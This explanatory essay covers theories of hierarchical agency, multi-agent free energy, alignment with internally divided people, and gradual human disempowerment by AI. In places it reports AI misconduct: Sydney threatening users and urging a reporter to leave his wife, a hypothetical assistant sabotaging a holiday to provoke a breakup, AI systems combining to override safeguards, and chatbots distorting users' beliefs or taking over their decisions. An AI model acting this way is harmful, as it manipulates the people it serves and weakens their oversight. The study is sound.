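**Cartesian frames**, by Scott Garrabrant and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offer a flexible way to divide the world into an agent and its environment, and to factor agents out of larger ones. But the objects in the theory have options and no goals, so it can't describe an agent that wants loyalty. Kulveit once hoped somebody would add goals. He prefers Garrabrant's later work on factored sets, though he does not think it solves the problem either.

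**Markets** come closest, because the whole and its parts influence each other. A logical inductor reasons about mathematical statements by running a market in which many simple traders bet on which are true. Their bets set the prices, which in turn affect which traders grow rich. Bounded rational inductive agents apply a similar idea to action. Small agents bid for control, and the winner pays its bid and receives the reward that follows. Filan noted that the bidding only works because every agent gets an allowance, so that even one that has been unlucky a million times can try again.

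Kulveit considers markets a very good topic but too narrow. Traders interact only through orders, and even a few private deals outside the market would change how it behaves. Competition can also push out the parts with less computing power. He would like to describe bad equilibria as well, such as people who sabotage themselves. A market can make a disloyal trader poor, but it has no goal about what its traders should want.

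Kulveit is more hopeful about active inference, because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs and lets predictions and errors flow in both directions. In principle, a corporation could firmly predict that its employees are loyal and act to make that true, much as a person predicts that their body will be warm and puts on a jacket. Nobody had worked this out mathematically at the time of the interview, and he called the project a moonshot.

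### Free energy with more than one agent

Kulveit's group started with the more tractable problem of how agents of limited rationality interact at a single level of the hierarchy. He suspects that a settlement between agents can depend on their limits, so making everyone smarter might upset it. He suggested testing this with board games, by checking whether the chance of winning from a given position changes when both players improve.

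*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak et al., 2024), a workshop paper that Kulveit co-wrote, gives each agent a biased model of the future that assigns high probability to the futures the agent prefers. The agent then minimises a free energy that measures how far its expectations diverge from that model. In a free-energy equilibrium, no agent can lower its own free energy by changing only its own behaviour, just as no player in a Nash equilibrium can gain utility by changing only their own strategy.

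A game with a single round shows how the two are related. Suppose agent i's biased model gives each outcome x a probability proportional to exp(β uᵢ(x)), where uᵢ is the agent's payoff and β is a positive number that says how sharply it prefers high payoffs. If free energy is the KL divergence from this model and the other players' strategies stay fixed, the agent minimises it by choosing the strategy qᵢ that maximises

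E[uᵢ] + H(qᵢ) / β

where E[uᵢ] is the expected payoff and H(qᵢ) is the entropy of the strategy, which is larger when the agent spreads its choices more evenly. The solution is to play each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected payoff of that move). Game theorists already knew this rule as the logit quantal response equilibrium, which *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) derives from the principle of maximum entropy. As β grows, the entropy term fades and only the Nash condition is left.

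In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. In the free-energy equilibrium, each player cooperates about 23 per cent of the time when β is 1 and less than 1 per cent of the time when β is 5, so players who optimise more sharply (those with a higher β) do worse as a pair.

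Hyland and colleagues propose to study cooperation by comparing such equilibria with the result of minimising the agents' free energies jointly. If one planner chose both moves to minimise the sum, both players would cooperate about 86 per cent of the time at a β of 5. The comparison measures what the players lose by acting separately. The planner is only a point of comparison and doesn't make the pair an agent, so the framework can't yet be used to describe a corporation as wanting loyalty.

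A group of active inference agents does not necessarily behave like one larger active inference agent. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) simulated agents that keep beliefs about one another and plan by expected free energy, the score that active inference gives to possible plans. In games with two and three players, the agents did not necessarily minimise the group's total expected free energy. One game was the Stag Hunt, where hunters do best by chasing a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. If everyone expects the others to hunt hares, no one gains by being the only one to switch, and the group keeps getting the worse outcome. These results rule out the simplest route to a scale-free theory, which is to add up the members' free energies and assume that the group minimises the sum. A superagent with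 preferences of its own might still minimise something else.

### A claimed unification that fails

Two papers from 2026 claim much more. Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, assign every possible coalition C an energy E(C), equal to minus the total value the coalition can achieve. They then define a collective free energy over probability distributions P on coalitions:

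F(P) = E_P[E(C)] − H(P) / β

The distribution that minimises F gives each coalition a probability proportional to exp(−β E(C)), a standard result from statistical physics. Their central theorem is that this distribution yields an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error that vanishes as β grows.

The prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to the theorem. The pair's best total is 6, from mutual cooperation, and neither player can secure that much alone, so at high β the distribution concentrates on the pair cooperating. Either player could then gain 2 by defecting. The same researchers' sequel, *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026), puts the largest possible gain at N ln 2 / β for N players. With two players and a β of 10, that is about 0.14, but the true gain is almost exactly 2. The proof fails because it treats a limit on the coalition's total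 as a limit on what one member can gain. It therefore leaves out the conflict between whole and part that a theory of hierarchical agency needs to describe.

The evidence in the first paper is no better. Bouchaffra and colleagues predict that an agent's influence on its group first rises and then falls as its senses become more precise, and they report this pattern in models of neurons, fish and cooperating AI agents. In all three models, the formula for a coalition's value includes a penalty that grows with the square of the precision. Without this penalty, influence would rise indefinitely. For the fish and the AI agents, the researchers state that they chose the size of the penalty to place the peak where they report it, and they added random noise to produce error bars. For the neurons, the printed formula peaks at a precision of about 3.15, but the reported peak is at 0.71.

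The sequel uses real data from vehicles at two Swiss roundabouts and finds a peak at a precision of about 4.1. But an algorithm that adjusted precision to stay near the peak did no better than fixed precisions of 2 and 5, so the peak hardly mattered over that range. According to the introduction, the paper also proves that collective free energy reaches its minimum when every agent is at its own peak, but the theorem establishes only that free energy has zero slope there. Since the proof equates free energy with the sum of the agents' contributions plus a constant, free energy would be at a maximum where each contribution is largest.

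### Sharing a cake

In 2025, Richard Ngo, who had recently left OpenAI, proposed a more promising direction called coalitional agency. He starts with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under reasonable-looking assumptions, if agents that maximise expected utility merge into a larger agent of the same kind, its utility function must be a weighted average of theirs.

Ngo imagines merging Alice and Bob, who each value every extra cake as much as the last, into one agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. If Alice has more weight, the merged agent gives her all the cake, and if Bob has more, he gets it all. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets the cake, and a tiny bribe could sway it. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a reason to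 break the deal. A weighted average of their utilities can't represent a value like fairness between them.

A commenter objected that agents with such preferences would not mind the third arrangement, because Alice should accept slightly more than twice the cake in half of all cases and none in the others. The merged agent can then serve whoever is easier to supply. Ngo agreed, but replied that this rewards each of them for exaggerating how hard they are to supply, and for leaving once they learn that no more cake is coming. The example therefore shows that the arrangement depends on trust, which the theorem assumes, rather than that the weighted average is irrational.

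Ngo therefore wants agents to merge into procedures that each member does best by following honestly, such as "I cut, you choose". In his sketch, subagents settle what to believe through a prediction market, bid in auctions to carry out plans, and vote on values. He argues that active inference is not yet scale-free, because the parts of an active inference agent cooperate with each other and the agent is strategic only towards others. His own proposal has trouble with Kulveit's third requirement. The procedure can give members reasons to stay loyal, but it is unclear how it could want them to be loyal. Ngo concedes that a decision procedure need not have beliefs or goals. He hopes to derive beliefs from the market's prices and goals from the votes, but has no proof that this works.

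*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) meets the first requirement more directly. It represents an agent's beliefs as a probability distribution over outcomes and merges agents by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies their probabilities, each raised to a weight, and rescales the result so that it is again a probability distribution. A group counts as unanimous if no member's expected welfare falls when the pooled distribution replaces its own. In the main case, an agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, so agents prefer outcomes they consider more likely.

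With only two outcomes, agents who disagree can't all benefit from pooling. An agent gains only if the pool gives a higher probability than the agent does to the outcome that agent thinks more likely, and when two agents pool, the result always lies between their own probabilities. It becomes possible for all to benefit with three outcomes. Suppose two agents both give outcome A 90 per cent, while one gives B 9 per cent and C 1 per cent and the other gives B 1 per cent and C 9 per cent. With equal weights, the pool gives A 93.75 per cent and B and C 3.125 per cent each. Each agent's expected welfare rises from about −0.358 to −0.318, because pooling raises the probability of A, the outcome they agree is most likely.

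The cult still passes the test. Members whose beliefs have come to match the group's lose nothing by joining it, so a fully converted cult is unanimous. Any test that measures members' welfare by their present beliefs will have this problem.

### Two coin flippers and no pair

The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy is not entirely convinced that the hierarchical frame matters, but she thinks somebody should work out when a system of agents counts as one agent. With a good answer, alignment researchers might even find that they can treat a human as a single agent and stop worrying about the parts. She offered a model that she called extremely simplistic.

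An agent makes a decision d, the world is in some state w, and a known process G(d, w) determines the probabilities of the outcomes. An observer may ascribe intent to an agent that chose d* if there are a belief ζ and a utility function u for which d* is the unique best choice, meaning that it alone maximises

E[u(o)], with w drawn from ζ(d) and o drawn from G(d, w)

The belief ζ(d) may depend on the decision d, so an agent can believe the world responds to its choice. For a group, the observer treats the members' joint choice as one decision and everyone else's choices as part of the world.

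In Kosoy's example, two players can each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip, and both choose to flip. An observer can explain this as a game of matching pennies, in which the first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ. Suppose the first player believes that the second will answer heads with tails, tails with heads, and a flip with a flip. Then heads and tails always lose, while flipping wins half the time, so flipping is the unique best choice. It is also the unique best choice for the second player, who believes that the first will copy them. Each player has to believe that the opponent's choice depends on their own, because if they expected the opponent to flip regardless, they would win half the time whatever they did, and no choice would be uniquely best.

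No such explanation works for the pair. Two flips produce each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four combinations' utilities. That average can't exceed the highest of the four, which the pair could have got for certain by choosing that combination. If all four are equal, flipping is no better than any other choice. If both players had chosen heads, the pair would have had intent, because that choice is uniquely best under a utility function that values only the outcome where both are heads.

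Unlike most of the alternatives, the model applies one definition at both levels and includes beliefs and goals. It also shows that a whole can lack intent even when its parts have it. But the pair's utility depends only on how the coins land, so the model cannot represent the pair as wanting its members to have different aims.

### Minds, scales and the agent at the top

Some critics doubt that the parts of a mind are agents. One commenter on Kulveit's post wrote that modelling a single human mind as several agents works very poorly, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Filan also told Kulveit that he wasn't sure he accepted this picture of the mind. The commenter expects the first AI systems of human-level generality to have components with different abilities and tendencies, none of them much like agents. Kulveit expects that such systems,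 like humans, can reasonably be modelled as composites. By Kulveit's definition of an agent, the dispute is about whether describing the parts in terms of beliefs and goals gives a shorter and more useful account, and neither side offered a comparison. The dispute doesn't affect the case of firms and states, since their parts include people.

Another commenter warned, drawing on physics, that the same rules rarely hold at every scale, and that the small parts of a system such as a cellular automaton hardly predict its large-scale behaviour. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly argues that a claim of agency at the collective level needs its own evidence, and that complex collective behaviour is not enough. Kosoy's model suggests that a scale-free theory can allow for some differences between scales, since applying its single definition to the players and to the pair gives different results.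 The objection is more serious for a theory in which superagents and subagents should also behave alike, as with the sum of free energies.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a practical reason to want a test for collective agency. Checking AI systems separately could miss risks that arise when they interact. Several fairly simple systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals and capabilities that none of them has alone, or combine harmless abilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

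The last objection is that only the agent at the top of the hierarchy needs to be aligned. Kulveit replied that "top" here refers to the whole as opposed to its parts, not to power. A university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent made of students, and it is much weaker than any of them. This answers the objection as worded, but a critic could instead say that only the most powerful agent needs to be aligned, whatever its level. Kulveit would then have to argue that this agent will itself have parts in conflict, or will serve people who do.

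## Conflicting wishes, institutions and gradual disempowerment

People already give AI systems conflicting wishes, and Kulveit thinks nobody has specified how the systems should resolve the conflicts. His main example is the chatbot, code-named Sydney, that Microsoft launched in Bing in early 2023. In long conversations, Sydney tended to drift into the role of something like a girl trapped in a machine. It threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him, that his marriage was empty and that he should leave his wife.

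Most people took this as plain misalignment. Kulveit did not dispute that Microsoft had failed, but he told Filan that basically everything Sydney did fits some interpretation of what people wanted from it. The reporter stayed with his wife and got a famous article, and a very perceptive model might have guessed from his questions that he wanted a shocking story. *The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) applies the same reading to Microsoft, simplifying its instructions to three: don't break the law or offend anyone, help the user, and be engaging. A declaration of love is engaging and inoffensive, though somewhat creepy. Part of the company probably enjoyed the publicity while another part worried about the bad press.

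Kulveit and Hadshar don't claim that Sydney was aligned, and their reading couldn't establish that it was. Nearly any behaviour satisfies somebody's wish, so finding a wish that Sydney's behaviour satisfied doesn't explain why it acted that way. The example does support the narrower point that developers who don't decide how an AI should handle conflicting wishes will get whatever its training happens to produce. They can partly fix this by ranking instructions so that the company's rules override the user's requests, but a ranking helps less when the conflict is within the company or the user.

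### Aligning an AI with a divided person

Kulveit and Hadshar treat alignment as a relation between an AI and whoever it serves, and then ask whether people are aligned with themselves in the same sense. Under most definitions the answer is no, or unclear. In their toy model, a person consists of parts with different preferences, a model of the world that the parts share, and a procedure that turns the parts' preferences into actions. An AI could align with such a person in several ways:

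- It could follow the output of the procedure, such as an explicit request. If someone asks for help to be more productive at work, the assistant might get them to stop caring about friends, family and sport.
- It could serve the parts directly and replace the procedure with a better one. Someone asks for help choosing a holiday with their partner. The assistant simulates years of their inner debate, concludes that they really want to break up, and books a horrible place to bring on the quarrel.
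- It could learn to represent the whole person and then give every component more computing power. Kulveit and Hadshar see this as the default when developers ignore the problem. Some values are harder to compute than others, so the outcome may depend more on what scales easily than on what the person originally wanted.

The best-known attempt at a general answer is coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The idea is roughly that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, as far as their wishes would then agree. Kulveit and Hadshar think this at least aims at the right problem, but they can't tell what it means in terms of training objectives and code. When Kulveit asked Filan what the equations look like, Filan said there aren't any.

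The lack of equations matters because the way an AI idealises people's wishes can change the result. Adults often discard the desires they had as children because they now find them foolish. A more intelligent AI might likewise discard desires that people still hold. Kulveit and Hadshar like the idea of letting people deliberate for thousands of years first, but an AI that could reliably arrange this would already have to be well aligned.

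Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proved a theorem that precisely answers part of the problem. Suppose several parties with different beliefs share a machine and choose a policy that can't be made better for one party without making it worse for another, as judged by each party's own beliefs. Over time, the policy must favour whoever best predicts what the machine will observe. In the simplest case, the machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to each observation. If two parts of a person start with equal weights, and one gives each day's events a probability of 0.8 while the other gives 0.5, the better predictor has about 110 times the weight after ten days. Both can accept this in advance if each trusts its own beliefs.

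Kulveit and Hadshar find the result "somewhat cruel", since a part can lose influence merely by forecasting badly. They add that a part with complicated values would have to use computing power to work them out, leaving less for modelling the world.

One commenter suggested telling an AI to do what people say without causing damage, instead of having it infer their values. Another replied that people already disagree about whether some kinds of surgery are harm or enhancement, and would disagree more about uploading a mind to a computer. As a simpler safeguard, the assistant could ask before it acts, which would have saved the holiday. But the person's answer would come from the same imperfect procedure, so asking limits the damage without settling which parts of the person the assistant should serve.

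### Why institutions treat people well

A firm or a state also has to combine conflicting wishes, and it now does most of its thinking with human brains. Kulveit argues that this gives institutions a practical reason to treat people reasonably well, because they need people's work and people can bargain over it. Corporations already do part of their thinking with spreadsheets, and as AI gets better at various kinds of thinking, an institution can gradually move that work from people to AI while continuing to act as the same agent. People then have less to bargain with, and Kulveit expects the good treatment that depended on their bargaining power to disappear by default, even if no AI rebels.

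The standard Nash bargaining model from economics illustrates a simple version of the argument. Each side gets what it could get alone, plus half of what the two gain by cooperating. Suppose an institution and its people can produce 100 together, while the institution could produce 20 without them and they could produce nothing without it. Cooperating gains them 80, so the people get 40. If AI lets the institution produce 90 alone, the gain falls to 10 and the people get 5.

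Economic growth can hide the change. If joint output rises to 1,000 and the institution can produce 900 alone, the people get 50, which is more than they started with but only a twentieth of the total. The example leaves out everything people can do besides work, such as voting, owning shares and rioting. Kulveit's conclusion holds only if these weaken too.

His evidence is a comparison with resource-rich states. In Western democracies, he said, the most important resource is the people. States that live on oil or diamonds need their citizens less, so they should be less democratic on average. Filan pointed out that Norway has a lot of oil and seems fine, and that Australia is "like five people and 20 gigantic mines" and is still democratic. Kulveit replied that such countries typically had decent institutions before they had the resource income. He also said he was predicting a correlation,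 which a few exceptions can't refute.

Political scientists have disputed that correlation for decades. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than otherwise similar states. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and concluded in 2011 that growing reliance on natural resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen then argued that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took much of the income that foreign companies had previously kept. This timing fits Kulveit's mechanism, because oil can't free a government from depending on its citizens unless the government gets the money. The finding is still contested, and the effect may be limited to some periods and places.

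Kulveit's reply about Norway also weakens his warning for established democracies. They would get powerful AI after building good institutions, so by his own account they should do relatively well. The best reply is that oil never replaced Norway's civil servants, judges or soldiers, but AI could replace all of them. Resource-rich states therefore show only what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes but still needs people to do its work.

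### From the interview to *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to society as a whole. It argues that institutions stay responsive to people partly because people act deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than deliberate action, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

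In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People can buy coffee mainly because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work, money stops flowing to workers by default, and production no longer has to follow what they want. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors with less of it, and the expectation of automation discourages people from training for a job. In one simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would be weak evidence against the scenario.

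In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, like the people who got 50 out of 1,000. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that cultural beliefs and practices have always needed human hosts. An ideology that ruined its community usually disappeared with it, which limited how harmful ideologies could get. That limit could disappear once AI systems create, spread and consume culture themselves. They offer Sydney as an early example. Users posted its conversations, the text reached the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behave like Sydney. A pattern can therefore spread through AI, but this one still needed human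 hosts, who shared the conversations because they found them fascinating.

Governments need people to pay taxes, do administrative work and serve in the police and army. Even a totalitarian state relies on police and soldiers who might refuse an order, and any government has to consider that its population could revolt. AI could generate the taxable income, do the paperwork, predict unrest and operate weapons.

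Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence the economy, culture and the state have on each other can do harm as easily as it can correct problems. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one of these systems can also create a weakness in another. If a government gives AI profits to citizens who no longer earn wages, it prevents poverty, but the citizens then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

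The proposed remedies start with measuring things like AI's share of GDP and the number of major corporate decisions AI systems make. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue. To strengthen people's influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individuals faithfully. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries gain by evading them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

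The interview already covered institutions moving their thinking to AI, the loss of bargaining power and the comparison with resource-rich states. The paper added most of the rest, including the account of how losses spread and the claim that disempowerment could end in human extinction.

The warning assumes only that people and institutions follow their local incentives, and the bargaining example treats an institution and its people as two ordinary players, so neither requires a theory of hierarchical agency. The lack of such a theory matters more for the remedies. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which would explain what it means for a whole civilisation of people and AI systems to serve its members. Their working definition, that an institution is aligned if it satisfies what people want, has the same problem as the example of the cult whose members approve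 of it. They concede that culture shapes people's preferences, so under this definition people who had learned to want whatever AI-run institutions provide would count as well served.

### Measurements of models and users

Kulveit's group has tested one way AI could disadvantage people in markets. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) took 109 product descriptions, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people, and had five language models write alternatives. The same five models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair of texts in both orders. Thirteen research assistants faced similar choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often the models and the assistants chose the item with the AI-written text.

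| Item | Text by GPT-4: people | Text by GPT-4: models | Text by GPT-3.5: people | Text by GPT-3.5: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is large for products and smaller or absent elsewhere. The human figures are rough because only six human assistants judged each type of item, and they were not real customers. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that larger and more diverse groups should repeat the comparison, and that the models may be reacting to style. They think reacting to style would still be a mistake, because the style of a description is poor evidence about the product, and that it would affect human sellers in the same way.

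The models don't seem to favour their own writing over that of other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and compared how often models chose their own text with how often they chose text by the other models. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A difference of five points would very probably have shown up in the data. A human seller can therefore get most of the advantage by having any good model write the description. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax". They consider it more speculative that the bias would push people out of markets, because that would require autonomous AI agents to do much of the trading. The models they tested are now several generations old.

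In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to individual users. They had Claude models check 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for the potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or take over decisions that ought to express the user's values. The most common severe cases involved the potential to distort beliefs, and they made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

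Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted distorted beliefs. In 0.018 per cent, they had typically sent a message the AI drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, even within the riskiest topics, though the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where the AI had taken over their actions or value judgements,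 which they often came to regret. So approval is a poor guide to whether an AI is serving someone, as it was with the cult. But training doesn't necessarily amplify the problem. When a model used to score answers in training picked the best of up to 32 answers, the rate of disempowering answers hardly changed.

This is a different kind of disempowerment from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. A person could see the world accurately, act on their own values, and still have no influence over the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest a connection. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone well before AI can replace people entirely. If such teams do work that departs from their human members' values, institutions could drift while people still appear to be in charge. The study doesn't test this, since it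 looked at single conversations, not at what organisations did with the results.

### Would people let it happen?

One objection, raised in *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, is that the framework assumes institutions are already aligned enough for corrective feedback to work. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions satisfy human preferences to some degree. If they do so only slightly, AI can still make matters worse, but remedies that preserve the present mechanisms are less useful.

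The historical precedents are also ambiguous. In a podcast episode summarised by Wilbin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks how kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. They lost power partly because they didn't control most of the new wealth. But revolutionaries overthrew some kings by force, and others may have given way because they feared the same fate. That looks more like the sudden takeovers that *Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts with its own scenario.

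The most developed criticism comes from Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, in *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička argues that the scenario includes only feedbacks that reinforce the loss of human influence, as if people would watch passively. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and striking American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. Jedlička adds that fear of advanced AI could transform politics before the technology arrives, so predicting disempowerment might help to prevent it.

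Besides reinforcing feedback, Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and protest, and give reasons to expect each to fall short. But they deal with revolt in a few paragraphs, and their answer assumes that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons will already work well by the time people resist.

People who organise early might win protections that they could no longer win later. In the bargaining example, the institution could produce 900 of the 1,000 alone, and the people got 50. If the people could credibly threaten to destroy 500 of that 900, they would get 300. If AI policing later reduced the possible damage to 20, they would get only 60.

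Jedlička's evidence doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that failed uprisings can strengthen the existing order. He also allows that gradual disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest interrupts it. The opposition he describes in 2026 is good evidence that the public isn't passive, but much of it seeks to protect particular jobs or limit particular uses, which is compatible with institutions continuing to need people less.

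He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able to absorb job losses than the United States. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this too, but worry that people would then have the least influence in the most powerful economies. Whether resistance can stop the process therefore depends partly on whether countries that protect human participation can keep up with those that don't, or persuade them to adopt similar rules.
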